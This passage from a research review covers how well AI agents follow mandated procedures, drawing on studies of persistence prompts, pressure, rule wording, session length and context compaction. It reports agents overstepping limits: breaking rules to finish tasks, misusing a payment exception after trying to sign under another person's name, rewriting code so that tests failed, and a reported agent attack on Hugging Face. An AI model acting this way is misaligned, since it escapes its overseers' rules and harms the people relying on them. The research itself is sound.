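- Whenever the agent stopped before meeting the goal, the harness sent an automated message telling it to continue, up to six times.

Violations rose in 21 of the 24 combinations of model and rule position, and the rise was statistically significant in 14. For rules in documents, violations rose by an average of 11.4 points. The comparison was controlled and used identical tasks, so it is good evidence that persistence causes additional violations.

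One run by Gemma 4 12B shows how this can happen. A research grant payment needed two signatures and had one. The written procedure allowed an exception only for re-sending a payment that the bank had returned. After the normal route failed, the agent tried to sign under an authorized person's name, which the tool rejected. It then stopped and reported that the payment was waiting for a signature. After the second automated message, the agent noted that the exception was for returned payments and used it anyway. When the user had stated the rule, the same model followed it through all six messages.

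The automated messages weren't the only cause. Among the 439 matched pairs where the agent broke the rule only with persistence, half of the violations came before any such message, when the agent had only the opening instructions. Lee and colleagues also sent only the label that marks a message as automated, without the request to continue. This made a significant difference in only one of 24 combinations, so getting another turn seems to matter less than being told to finish.

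The effect sizes for different models aren't directly comparable, because the harness's default instructions varied. The two gpt-oss models received an extra passage about continuing to use tools, and they had two of the three largest increases for rules in documents. Lee and colleagues tested only one harness and no proprietary models. They made the models persistent through prompts, so the results don't show what happens when training makes a model persistent. OpenAI's August 2026 report on its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, describes similar behavior in trained agents. By Lee and colleagues' account, agents trained to be persistent rarely gave up and increasingly used forbidden methods on tasks they couldn't solve. The report describes an incident and doesn't compare these agents with less persistent ones.

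Persistence also can't account for most of the violations, because the average violation rate for document rules was already 32.2% without it, about three-quarters of the rate with it. These agents had not skipped their preparation. In 98.3% of the document violations with persistence, the rule had appeared in a tool result before the agent first used a work tool. A language model reviewed a sample of the violations that occurred only with persistence, and judged that the agent had written the rule down before acting in 87 of 98 document cases. The reason agents gave most often for going ahead was the user's goal, which they cited in 83% of the judged violations.

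These agents read the rule and broke it because following it would have kept them from reaching the goal. A reading requirement only delays the goal, since an agent told to finish could read both documents first. The result applies more directly to a handoff such as "Ask before changing the database".

### Pressure from people

An agent may also skip a procedure because someone senior wants the task done quickly. Zhao and colleagues tested this with MAC-Bench, the benchmark from *Beyond Goodhart's Law*. They had language models extract 847 rules from sources such as data protection law and security standards, and build 4,128 scenarios around them. Each scenario takes place in a simulated environment with databases, files and other services. The requests apply up to four kinds of pressure: authority, such as an order from the chief executive; urgency; a personal appeal; and vague wording.

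The main results come from 12 models working under both authority and urgency in AutoGen, a harness in which several agents divide up the task. Compliance here is a weighted average over the applicable rules, so it resembles per-item compliance.

| Model | Tasks completed | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.2% | 35.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 97.1% | 28.4% |
| GPT-4o | 96.8% | 38.5% |
| Claude 3.5 | 94.5% | 45.6% |
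| DeepSeek-V3 | 93.9% | 19.8% |
| Claude 3 | 91.4% | 52.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.3% | 18.2% |

Zhao and colleagues also tested six models under one kind of pressure at a time. GPT-5's compliance was 99.1% with a neutral request, 71.4% with a personal appeal, 62.5% with urgency, 48.3% with vague wording and 40.2% with authority. Authority had the largest average effect, lowering compliance by 48.8 points. Like the persistence experiment, this one changes the supposed cause and measures the result.

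But a developer who types "add a phone number to the customer form" applies none of these pressures. All six models complied at least 94% of the time when requests were neutral, so MAC-Bench doesn't explain why an agent skips its reading after an ordinary request. That rate contrasts sharply with the results for coding agents given ordinary issues to fix, which suggests that the benchmark's rules are easier to follow when users apply no pressure.

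Zhao and colleagues interpret their results as a trade-off between success and compliance. The comparison of four harnesses fits this interpretation. With GPT-4o as the model, AutoGen completed the most tasks (96.8%) and had the lowest compliance (38.5%), while ReAct, a simple single-agent loop, completed the fewest (88.5%) and had the highest compliance (72.1%). But across all 12 models, the rank correlation between completion and compliance is about +0.54, so models that finished more tasks also tended to follow more rules.

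One proposed explanation for why ReAct does better than AutoGen is that AutoGen spreads responsibility among agents that each attend to their own subtask, so none keeps track of the whole policy. Another is that ReAct requires the model to justify each action. Both are plausible, but the harnesses differ in their instructions, number of agents and how those agents interact, and the experiment didn't vary these separately.

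The results closest to a coding team's procedures are those for DevOps, the work of deploying and running software. Under high pressure, compliance among five models ranged from 10 to 35% in DevOps, compared with 25 to 60% in writing secure code. Zhao and colleagues report that agents often skipped steps such as running a backup script, which counts as preparation here. However, the DevOps percentages combine all DevOps rules, so they don't show how often agents acted before they had prepared.

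## Does the wording, length or position of an instruction matter?

In controlled tests, moving a rule within a context file or making the file longer had no detectable effect on compliance. Rewording the rule changed compliance, sometimes by a very large amount, and so did changing the model. But both main experiments used a rule that requires a one-line comment, which is much easier to follow than "Read docs/architecture.md and docs/migrations.md before editing any code".

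### Length, position and number of files

*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) varied four features of a context file. The target rule required every new or modified function to begin with the comment "// @tracked", and the stated reason was an internal code audit. After each session, a script checked the first line of every function the agent had added or changed.

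The experiment, published in May 2026, covers 1,650 Claude Code sessions and 16,050 functions in two TypeScript projects. Agents without a context file wrote 1,669 functions and never added the comment, so when agents did add it, they were responding to the rule. The results below are for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code 2.1.92.

| Feature | Versions compared | Functions with the comment |
|---|---|---|
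| Length of the file | 25, 100, 250 and 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
| Line containing the rule | 2, 63, 128, 187 and 250 | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% |
| Number of files | CLAUDE.md alone; plus AGENTS.md; plus two more in subdirectories | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |
| Contradicting rule in AGENTS.md | Absent, present | 63.7%, 64.1% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, and neither were the effects of the three combinations of features that McMillan tested. The shortest file had the lowest compliance of the four lengths. The contradicting rule prohibited all comments inside function bodies except documentation. Adding it barely changed compliance, even though an agent couldn't obey both rules.

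### No effect, or none detected?

A non-significant result can mean that a feature has no effect or that the experiment was too small to detect one. To distinguish between these, McMillan calculated Bayes factors for length and the contradicting rule. A Bayes factor compares how probable the data are under two hypotheses, here that the feature has an effect and that it has none.

```
BF₁₀ = P(data | some effect) / P(data | no effect)

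Length:              BF₁₀ = 0.096, or about 10 to 1 for no effect
Contradicting rule:  BF₁₀ = 0.053, or about 19 to 1 for no effect
```

The odds depend on how large an effect one expected beforehand. If one expected only a small effect, the two hypotheses predict similar data, so the evidence is weaker. Under the least favourable assumption that McMillan tried, the odds were still about 5 to 1 for each feature. The length calculation seems to assume that compliance rises or falls steadily with length, so it is better evidence against "longer is worse" than against a dip at one particular length.

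Position and number of files have no such support, so McMillan only failed to find an effect for either. He argues that the experiment rules out effects above about six percentage points, because the margin of error on the largest differences was 5.9 points. This seems mistaken, because the margin applies around the observed difference, which was also 5.9 points between the top and bottom lines. The interval therefore runs from about zero to about twelve points, so a true drop of ten points would still fit the data. The same is true of the drop with two extra files in subdirectories.

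### The task and the model mattered more

Compliance varied much more between tasks than between versions of the file.

| Task | Functions per run | Functions with the comment |
|---|---|---|
| Add a health-check endpoint | 1.0 | 82.6% |
| Build a button component | 1.2 | 84.4% |
| Add a login system | 16.0 | 72.7% |
| Refactor a sidebar | 17.5 | 45.1% |
| Build an analytics dashboard | 15.0 | 71.3% |

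The sidebar and the dashboard involved similar numbers of functions, but their compliance rates were 26.2 percentage points apart. The sidebar was the only task that mainly changed existing code. An agent that edits a line in the middle of a function has to go back to the top to add the comment, and it may forget to do this more easily than when it writes the function from scratch. But this is one pair of tasks that differ in many other ways, and McMillan doesn't conclude that modifying code is generally harder.

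The model and the project mattered too. With the same context file, Claude Opus 4.6 added the comment to 54.9% of functions and Sonnet 4.6 added it to 67.7%. Sonnet's rate dropped to 56.7% in the larger of the two projects. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 82.0% in the runs where it wrote code, but it used a newer version of Claude Code with different reasoning settings, so the improvement may not come from the model.

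The share of sessions with the comment on every function was far lower than these percentages suggest. Only 394 of the 1,150 main sessions had no omissions, and the counts for the two smallest tasks imply that at least 378 of those 394 were on those two tasks. That leaves at most 16 of the 690 sessions on the three larger tasks, or about 2%. A team that needed the comment on every function would therefore have found it missing somewhere in almost every session on the larger tasks, wherever it had placed the rule in the file.

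### One rule in four wordings

McMillan kept the wording of the rule the same throughout. Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, did the reverse. They always put the rule on the last line of the context file and varied only how they phrased it. The rule required the comment "# @tracked" directly below the opening line of each Python function that the agent added or changed. It came in four versions:

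- A direct command to add the comment to "every Python function you add or modify".
- The same command with a reason, which was that an audit system uses the marker to find functions that agents have touched.
- A conditional, which began "If you add or modify a Python function".
- A prohibition, "Never add or modify a Python function without the comment".

The experiment, from November 2026, used 86 tasks from 10 real repositories that already had context files. Four harness-model pairs attempted each task three times with each wording, for 4,128 sessions. A session counted as compliant only if every relevant function had the comment, so the table shows all-items compliance.

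| Wording | Claude Opus 5 (Claude Code) | Claude Sonnet 5 (Claude Code) | gpt-oss-120b (qwen-code) | Qwen3-Coder-Next (qwen-code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct command | 78.0% | 71.6% | 6.7% | 1.3% |
| Command with a reason | 77.2% | 49.4% | 20.4% | 0.8% |
| Conditional | 64.2% | 35.6% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Prohibition | 70.7% | 17.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

For Claude Opus 5, compliance was significantly lower with the conditional wording than with either form of command, and no other difference was significant. Wording mattered much more for Claude Sonnet 5, whose compliance ranged from 17.3% to 71.6%, with significant differences between every pair of wordings. A team that tested a prohibition only on Opus 5 might be satisfied with 71% compliance, then switch to the cheaper Sonnet 5 and get about 17% from the same file.

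Giving a reason for the instruction made no difference to Opus 5's compliance, lowered Sonnet 5's by 22 points, and tripled gpt-oss-120b's, so no single wording was best for every model. The two open models rarely complied with any wording. The harness may be partly responsible, because they ran only in qwen-code.

### Why might a conditional fail?

Tsuchida and colleagues suggest that a conditional instruction adds a step, because the agent must first judge whether its action meets the condition, and it may never do so. This is plausible, since an agent concentrating on a bug may not classify its edit as "modifying a function". But the direct command also applies only to functions that the agent adds or modifies, so the agent has to recognise the same situation in both versions.

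The word "every" may also explain some of the gap. Both commands contain "every Python function", while the conditional and the prohibition contain "a Python function". An agent could read the second phrase loosely and add the comment only to the first function it writes, and the session would fail because the scoring requires the comment on all of them. Comparing how many failed sessions had the comment on some functions with how many had it on none would help show how often this happened.

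Tsuchida and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one sentence per style, so they can't separate the effect of the style from that of the particular sentence. They also caution that the 86 tasks come from only 10 repositories, which could make the differences look more certain than they are. Still, the conditional did worse than both commands for all three models that showed any significant effect of wording.

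Some procedures are conditional however they are worded. "Ask before changing the database", for example, applies only if the task involves the database. A team could still write "Ask before every database change" instead of "If you change the database, ask first", but nobody seems to have tested whether this helps with a handoff.

### From a comment to a procedure

A marker comment is a weak stand-in for a real procedure, so the effects could be larger or smaller for a rule with several steps. Length might matter more, because the agent has to connect steps that may be far apart in a long file. Or position might matter less, because the agent needs the reading rule only once, at the start, when it has just received the file. McMillan leaves open whether the results apply to rules such as running the test suite before reporting completion.

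The absolute rates are even less likely to carry over to procedures. Agents left out the comment in more than a third of functions in McMillan's main sessions, although the rule is too simple to misunderstand. In the few sessions where the agent explicitly acknowledged the rule, 28% of functions still lacked the comment. An agent can skip a step of a procedure in the same way, but it can also misread a step, take the steps in the wrong order, or decide that a step isn't worth the effort. As noted earlier, quoting a rule led agents to disclose more often but not to run checks more often, so a result for one kind of rule may not hold for another.

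### Does a context file help the agent finish the task?

Many teams write context files hoping for better code as well as compliance. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) tested whether the files improve code, using CTXbench, a set of 138 tasks from 12 Python repositories whose developers had written their own context files. Each agent attempted every task once without a context file, once with a file it had generated using its harness's built-in command, and once with the developers' file. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran in Claude Code, two GPT models in Codex, and a Qwen model in Qwen Code.

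| Context file | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.1 mini | Qwen3-30B-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.2% | 65.2% | 54.3% | 45.7% |
| Generated by the agent | 65.2% | 68.1% | 50.7% | 47.1% |
| Written by developers | 70.3% | 68.1% | 55.8% | 53.6% |

Neither developers' files nor generated files changed the success rate significantly compared with no file. Developers' files raised it by an average of 2.4 percentage points and generated files lowered it by about 2, and the difference between the two was significant. Gloaguen and colleagues report the difference as 7%, but that appears to be a relative figure, since the table shows an average difference of about four percentage points.

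An earlier version of the abstract claimed that context files "generally reduce" success. The current version no longer makes that claim, but people still repeat it, for example in McMillan's paper.

The extra cost is much clearer. Generated files raised the cost per task by 20% on an older benchmark and 23% on CTXbench. Developers' files raised it by an average of about 19%, based on the four agents' reported costs. With a context file, agents ran more tests, searched more and read more files. When the file mentioned uv, a Python package manager, agents called it 1.6 times per task, compared with fewer than 0.01 times otherwise. Some of that difference must come from the repositories, since projects that mention uv are the ones that use it. But Gloaguen and colleagues are probably right that a failure to follow instructions doesn't explain the flat success rates.

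They also removed one kind of content at a time from the generated files and ran GPT-5.2 again. Removing the instructions about testing cut the cost of a CTXbench task from $0.47 to $0.37, while the success rate only fell from 68.1% to 66.7%. So a required step can add a fifth or more to the cost with little effect on the success rate. That may still be worth it if the team needs the step for another reason, such as an audit.

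Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, reached a similar result with newer models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 53.3% of its runs without a context file and 55.6% with one, while GPT-5.5 went from 58.8% to 56.9%. The experiment was small, with 15 tasks for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 17 for GPT-5.5. Khatri estimates that a design of this size would miss even a 30-point effect about four times in ten. Khatri also examined runs that had narrowly failed and found mostly design or implementation mistakes that no line in the file would have prevented.

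The context file for the opshin compiler repository warned that the full test suite takes over 20 minutes. With the file, Claude Code ran the whole suite 2.44 times per run, compared with 3.67 without it, and finished sooner. This is weak evidence, because Khatri found the pattern only after looking through the data and it covers just four tasks. But it suggests that a concrete fact about a command can change how an agent works even when the final result stays the same.

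### When following the file causes errors

Higher compliance with a context file is an improvement only if the file is correct, and these files go out of date. Xu and Wu cite a survey of 441 company repositories in which 73.8% of AI configuration files had never changed after their first commit. For 24 days, the AGENTS.md in OpenAI's Codex repository included an instruction to update a document that the maintainers had already deleted.

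Xu and Wu tested what agents do when a project's context file conflicts with its existing code. They built 40 small Python projects in which the code consistently used one convention and the context file prescribed another. For example, the code used logging and the file prescribed print. Each convention appeared in both roles, so an agent's own preference couldn't explain the result. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol then added a feature to each project.

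The agents followed the outdated AGENTS.md file in 90.1% of 720 choices and the existing code in 4.2%. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in its final reply in 79 of 80 runs, while Codex CLI mentioned it in 2 of 80. In 20 runs, Codex CLI also rewrote existing modules to match the file, removing a median of 198 lines, and the project's original tests failed in 17 of those runs. In one, the agent replaced a data type with plain text constants, as AGENTS.md required, and the tests could no longer import the type.

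The remedy was one sentence in the user's personal instruction file directing the agent to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" when a repository's documentation and code disagree, and to report each inconsistency. With this sentence, agents followed the code in 91.4% of choices, reported conflicts in all 160 runs, and stopped rewriting existing modules. The share of runs that passed the tests rose from 89.4% to 100%.

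This is the largest effect of any added sentence in these experiments, whereas McMillan's contradicting rule had no effect. Xu and Wu's sentence specified which source takes priority, while McMillan's AGENTS.md contained a competing rule and left the agent to choose. Teams with several sources of instructions may therefore gain more from stating an order of priority than from rearranging the files.

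But the sentence could backfire if the code is outdated and the file is correct. A team that has just adopted logging may add the rule to AGENTS.md because most modules still use print. Agents given the sentence would probably keep writing print. Xu and Wu tested only projects where the file was outdated, so they didn't measure this risk. The sentence also does little to help with outdated procedures, since existing code rarely shows whether a required step still makes sense.

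### How does common advice hold up?

The most common advice is to keep context files short. Anthropic recommends fewer than 200 lines and warns that longer files reduce adherence. Dos Santos and colleagues reviewed 14 articles, 10 of which also warn against long files, and found that 42 of 100 popular repositories had files over 200 lines. One project cut its file from 598 lines to 149, partly because its developers believed that models work better with files of 150 to 200 lines.

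McMillan found about the same compliance with files of 100, 250 and 500 lines, which doesn't support a limit of 200. Gloaguen and colleagues also found no clear relationship between a file's length and either success or cost. Anthropic's best-practices guide suggests that if Claude keeps breaking a rule, the file is probably too long and the rule is getting lost. Within the range McMillan tested, however, shortening the file probably wouldn't improve compliance.

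There are still good reasons to shorten an instruction file. McMillan tracked one rule and filled the rest of the file with other material, so the experiment can't show whether agents followed everything else. An agent has more chances to break at least one rule in a file with 40 rules than in a file with 10, even if length has no effect on any single rule. Some files also run to several thousand lines, and nobody has tested files that long in this way.

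Some developers put their most important rules at the top or bottom of the file, or in both places. This practice comes from research on long prompts, which found that models often used information at the beginning and end better than information in the middle. McMillan found no such pattern in a 250-line file, but that file was only about two to three thousand tokens long, much shorter than the prompts in the earlier research.

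No controlled test appears to have examined repeating a rule within a context file. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models*, from July 2026, reports that the company could delete repeated examples from Claude Code's system prompt and keep the instructions for each tool in one place. This is a developer's experience with tool instructions, not a measurement for project rules, but it gives no reason to expect repetition to help much with recent models.

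Anthropic's guide also recommends emphasis, such as "IMPORTANT" or "YOU MUST". Neither McMillan nor Tsuchida and colleagues compared the same rule with and without capitals. McMillan's rule contained "MUST" in every session, and agents still didn't follow it for more than a third of functions, so capitals don't guarantee compliance, though they may help a little. If a team marks every line as important, the emphasis can't show the agent which rule takes priority.

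Anthropic's documentation, as quoted by dos Santos and colleagues, warns that Claude may choose arbitrarily between two conflicting rules. In McMillan's experiment, the agent mostly followed the more specific rule in CLAUDE.md, which also came with a reason. Its choice evidently wasn't arbitrary, since random choices should have cut compliance to roughly half its usual level. Two equally specific rules might produce a different result, and removing the contradiction takes little effort.

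The advice to be concrete is probably the most useful for procedures, although none of these experiments tested it. Anthropic's example is to write "Run npm test before committing" instead of "Test your changes". The concrete version names a command and a deadline, so the team could check the trace to see whether the agent had complied, even if the wording didn't raise compliance.

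## Does compliance fade during a long session?

An agent that follows a rule at the start of a session may break it two hours later, either because the rule is still in the prompt but has less influence on what the model does, or because compaction has removed it. The evidence that rules lose influence is patchy and varies greatly by task. There is stronger evidence that compaction removes rules, and instructions about how to work are among those it removes most often.

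Any fading of compliance would affect the example project's three rules differently. The reading rule applies at the start of a session, the database rule at any point, and the linter rule at the end, when the history is longest.

### A decline within one session

In the marker-comment experiment, McMillan also recorded the order in which agents wrote their functions. Each further function went with 5.6% lower odds that the agent would add the comment, an odds ratio of 0.944. Odds are the probability of compliance divided by the probability of non-compliance. If the effect were the same at every step, an agent that started at 90% would reach about 80% after fourteen more functions:

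```
Odds at the start:            0.90 / 0.10 = 9
Odds after 14 more functions: 9 × 0.944¹⁴ ≈ 4.0
Compliance at that point:     4.0 / (1 + 4.0) ≈ 0.80
```

But the effect varied between steps, and it varied greatly between tasks. The last column below shows the same calculation with each task's own odds ratio.

| Task | Change in odds per function | 90% becomes, after 14 more functions |
|---|---|---|
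| Add a login system | +0.5% (not significant) | 91% |
| Refactor a sidebar | −4.5% | 83% |
| Build an analytics dashboard | −16.9% | 40% |

Compliance also varied within each task. In the login task, it fell early and then recovered, so the average trend was flat. In the dashboard task, it fell mainly in component files, which hold the building blocks of a page. Among the first three functions of a session, agents added the comment to 98% of component functions. That rate dropped to 66% among the fourth to fifteenth functions and 14% among the sixteenth to twenty-third. Compliance stayed high in page and layout files. Overall compliance seemed to recover late in some sessions, but mostly because agents were writing more pages and layouts by then.

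The cause of the decline in compliance is hard to identify. Agents may write more small helper functions later in a session, and they might omit the required comment from these no matter when they write them. McMillan found that the mix of functions did change over a session, but couldn't tell whether this caused the decline. Researchers could separate the effects of function type and position in the session by asking agents for the same functions in a different order.

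McMillan did not plan this analysis but noticed the pattern while inspecting the data, which raises the risk of a chance finding. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the trend, because it was very strong statistically and also appeared with Claude Opus 4.6 and in the second project. However, those runs used the same task design, so a misleading mix of functions could have affected them too. McMillan asks for an independent replication before anyone treats the effect as robust.

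In the 756 sessions with at least one omission, the first omission typically came at the fourth function. McMillan suggests that some agents may have failed to adopt the rule at the start rather than drifted away from it. The timing of the first omission is weak evidence for that, because agents added the comment to about 62% of functions on the three larger tasks, and an agent that complied at random at that rate would typically omit the comment by its second function. After the first omission, agents still added the comment 55% of the time, so they hadn't abandoned the rule.

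These sessions each started from a single prompt and had a median of 14 turns, so they were much shorter than a day of real work. Ding and colleagues also analysed OctoBench results by number of turns, but harder tasks again tend to have longer runs, and a longer run can trigger more checklist items for the agent to fail.

### Do prohibitions fade faster than requirements?

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tested whether compliance fades differently depending on the type of rule. The April 2026 experiment put 12 models through a scripted conversation about a broken web application. At turn 2, the model read a policy file with eight formatting rules. Three required adding something, such as an incident number in every reply, and five prohibited something, such as bullet points or the word "however". After a varying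 number of further turns, the user asked for a long incident report, and a script checked it against all eight rules.

The table shows the percentage of reports that followed some of these rules, with 30 trials in each cell.

| Turn of the report | Mistral Large 3: no bullet points | Mistral Large 3: no code blocks | Mistral Large 3: incident number | Qwen 3.5: no bullet points | Qwen 3.5: incident number |
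|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 73% | 100% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| 10 | 53% | 93% | 100% | 37% | 100% |
| 13 | 37% | 73% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 16 | 33% | 77% | 100% | 27% | 100% |
| 20 | 27% | 80% | 100% | 20% | 100% |
| 25 | 20% | 53% | 100% | 10% | 100% |

Gamage concludes that compliance with prohibitions decays while compliance with required additions persists. The contrast is striking for these two models and these rules, but the general claim goes well beyond the data. Only four of the 12 models have results for individual rules, and most of the decay is in compliance with the ban on bullet points. At turn 25, compliance was still at least 93% for 15 of the 20 pairs of model and prohibition. Gemma 4 31B broke none of the rules in this version of the test.

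Required additions didn't always persist either. Qwen 3.5 left out a required closing tag in more than half of its reports at every depth, and agents became less likely to write McMillan's required marker comment as a session went on.

How strongly a rule conflicts with the model's habits may matter more than whether it forbids or requires something. Models ordinarily use bullet points in incident reports, so a rule against them is harder to follow than a rule against one particular word. If so, agents might break the rule "Ask before changing the database" because they are inclined to finish the job, and not just because it prohibits something. Gamage tested only formatting rules, so this remains a guess.

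### Weaker attention, or copying?

Gamage favors an explanation based on attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs the earlier parts of its prompt. In this account, the policy file shares the model's attention with more text as the conversation grows, until it has too little weight to override the model's default behavior.

Models may also copy their own recent replies. A reply that begins with a required "STATUS:" label gives the model an example to follow. If bullet points are banned, a reply without them leaves no such visible example, but a single reply with them gives the model a violation to copy. Models would then keep including required elements, and would keep breaking a prohibition once they had broken it.

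Gamage accepts that copying fits the data and that the experiment can't separate it from weakening attention, but still favours the attention explanation. Gamage argues that if copying sustained the additions, compliance with them should have been high from turn 5, and for Nemotron 120B it wasn't. This isn't convincing, because a model can copy a pattern only after it has started. Nemotron's results look more like copying than weakening attention. Between turns 5 and 25, its compliance rose from 43% to 87% for the closing tag, from 57% to 100% for the "STATUS:" label, and from 37% to 100% for the incident number. If attention had weakened with distance from the policy file, all three should have fallen.

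A second part of the experiment is also evidence against the attention account. Gamage added the definitions of 20 cloud-computing tools, about 10,000 tokens, to the prompt, and violations tended to increase. If the amount of text weakens attention to the policy, neutral text of similar length should increase violations too. Gamage tested neutral text on two models, and it reproduced 38% of the increase in Gemini 2.5 Flash and none of it in Llama 3.3 70B. In these two models, the content of the added text therefore mattered more than its length.

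Some evidence suggests instead that the text in a long prompt crowds out the policy. Across about 4,000 trials, the number of tokens in the prompt predicted failures, but the number of turns did not. Nobody could check the attention weights, because the companies that serve these models don't expose them. A better test, which Gamage leaves for future work, would give the model a long history in which every earlier reply had been edited to follow the rules. If the model still broke them, copying its own mistakes couldn't be the reason.

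If an agent tends to copy how it handled a repeated step earlier, skipping the linter after each of its first three changes leaves three bad examples in its history, where running it would have left three good ones. A team would then gain most by checking the agent's work early in the session.

Gamage recommends repeating the rules at least every 7 turns for Qwen 3.5 and every 10 for Mistral Large 3. Gamage states in the abstract that this restores compliance, but reports no trial of it. The intervals are also too long, because compliance with the bullet-point rule has already fallen to 50% by the end of them.

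### How compaction removes text

Compaction is a more drastic change, because it replaces the text that the model receives. Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, examined how several harnesses do it, including Codex 0.125.0, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and OpenCode. The details differ, but the process is roughly the same:

1. The harness counts the tokens in the history and compares the total with a threshold, often 90 to 95% of the context window.
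2. Some harnesses try cheaper measures first. Claude Code compresses large tool outputs, and OpenCode can delete the outputs of old tool calls.
3. If the history is still too long, the harness sends it to a model, normally the one doing the task, with a fixed prompt asking for a summary.
4. The summary replaces the history, and the agent continues from there.
5. When the history fills up again, the model summarizes the earlier summary together with everything that has happened since.

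Because of the last step, a rule missing from one summary will usually be missing from all later ones. The harness may keep the full conversation on disk, but doesn't send it to the model. Tirmazi and colleagues estimate that making a fresh summary from the full record for every query would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes per query, with Claude Fable 5 and a history of 800,000 tokens. Codex shows users a warning that "long threads and multiple compactions can cause the model to be less accurate".

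The model also has to write the summary before it knows what the user will ask for next, so it can't know whether "Ask before changing the database" will matter. The three lines of the example file take up only a few dozen tokens and would easily fit in the summary, but the model will include them only if it judges them worth keeping.

After compaction, a harness can reload a context file from disk. Instructions and corrections that the user typed during the session have no such backup, because they are just messages in the history.

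### What do summaries leave out?

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, October 2026) provides the best evidence from real work. It uses 44 sessions in which people worked with Claude Code and compaction occurred at least once. A language model read each conversation up to the compaction and listed the user's stated constraints that still applied, 269 in total. A model then read only the next summary and judged whether an agent working from it would still know about each constraint.

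About 81% of the constraints survived, but the losses were very uneven.

| Kind of constraint | Example | Dropped from the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Feature requirement | Show a warning under a certain condition | 6.2% |
| Process instruction | Pause for review between phases | 35.9% |
| Scope exclusion | Leave a certain file alone | 36.8% |
| All 269 constraints | | 19% |

Summaries omitted instructions about how to work and what to leave alone roughly six times as often as they omitted descriptions of what to build. Mandated procedures are mostly instructions of these two kinds. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary focuses on what it needs to continue the task, and an agent can continue without the instruction to pause for review. The agent can also recover many feature requirements from the code it has already written, but it can't recover the instruction to pause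 that way.

The sample is small, with 96 feature requirements and 39 process instructions. The 35.9% means that 14 of the 39 process instructions were dropped, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 23 to 52%. That is still well above the range for feature requirements, about 3 to 13%. A second judge from a different model family found more losses overall (24.5%) but the same contrast between feature requirements and process instructions.

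The share of user constraints that survive compaction also depends on the test. Salle and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark, COMPINT, in which only about 17% survived. COMPINT used mostly open models with smaller context windows and produced artificial compactions by cutting off the history at 100,000 tokens.

### Do the losses add up?

Salle and colleagues studied repeated compaction using ProgramBench, a benchmark in which an agent has to rebuild an existing program from scratch. The opening message contained three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. They used the OpenCode harness, whose summary prompt included an explicit instruction to list constraints that should persist.

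On average, the first summary in a run left out 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth left out 1.93, and the thirtieth left out 2.65. GPT-5.3-Codex left out an average of 2.73 rules per summary and GPT-5.4 left out 1.76, while Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51 and never left out all three in the same summary.

The actual rise over time is probably less steep than in these averages. The GPT models compacted much more often than Claude Opus 4.6, at least when the threshold was low, so the later summaries must come mostly from the models that lost the most rules from the start. The figure for the thirtieth summary is close to GPT-5.3-Codex's average over all its summaries. Losses must accumulate to some extent, since nothing restores a missing rule, but the pooled averages also reflect the change in which models are counted.

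Task results are a poor indicator of whether compliance is fading. For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the two models with context windows of about a million tokens that compacted regularly, compacting earlier and more often made no measurable difference to benchmark scores. An agent can reread its files and finish the program without remembering the procedure it was told to follow.

### Do agents break the rules that summaries drop?

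Dropping a rule causes harm only if the agent would otherwise have followed it, and Salle and colleagues found no clear increase in violations when rules were dropped. In the real sessions, agents violated 7 of the 24 dropped constraints that later became relevant (29%), compared with 26 of 137 preserved ones (19%). On ProgramBench, agents broke a dropped rule in 0.6% of cases and a preserved one in 0.3%. Both differences could easily be due to chance. For process instructions alone, agents violated 4 of 7 dropped instructions and 3 of 19 preserved ones, which suggests that dropping them may increase violations, but there were very few cases.

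Compaction also can't explain most of the first violations in Claude Opus 4.6's runs on the two main ProgramBench tasks. Twelve runs broke a rule, and ten of them did so before any compaction.

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, found a much larger effect in a controlled experiment. In each of nine tasks, Chen gave an agent a company policy, filled the history with routine work, and then asked for something the policy prohibited. Most of the requests were for office actions, such as emailing a document outside the company or spending more than $100, though a few involved databases. A program checked the agent's final tool call. With the policy and the full history in the prompt, none of the seven models violated the policy. The table shows what the models did after compaction and when they had never received a policy.

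| Model | Violations after compaction | Violations with no policy at all |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 59% | 37% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 59% | 48% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 41% | 56% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 30% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4% | 63% |
| GLM-5.1 | 0% | 44% |
| All seven | 30% | 47% |

In a check of 81 runs whose history had been compacted into a summary, agents violated the policy in none of the 18 where the summary kept it and in 40% of the 63 where the summary omitted it. GLM-5.1 violated the policy in 60% of runs when the summary omitted it and in none when Chen put it back into the same summary. It also never violated the policy with an uncompressed history of 5,900 tokens. This is good evidence that the missing text caused the violations, but a history of that length is too short to rule out compliance fading in long sessions.

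The model that writes the summary can affect compliance more than the model that acts on it. GLM-5.1 seemed immune in the main experiment because its own summaries retained the policy. It broke the policy in 53% of runs when given a summary written by DeepSeek. A team that uses a cheaper model for summaries could therefore lose rules that its main model would have retained.

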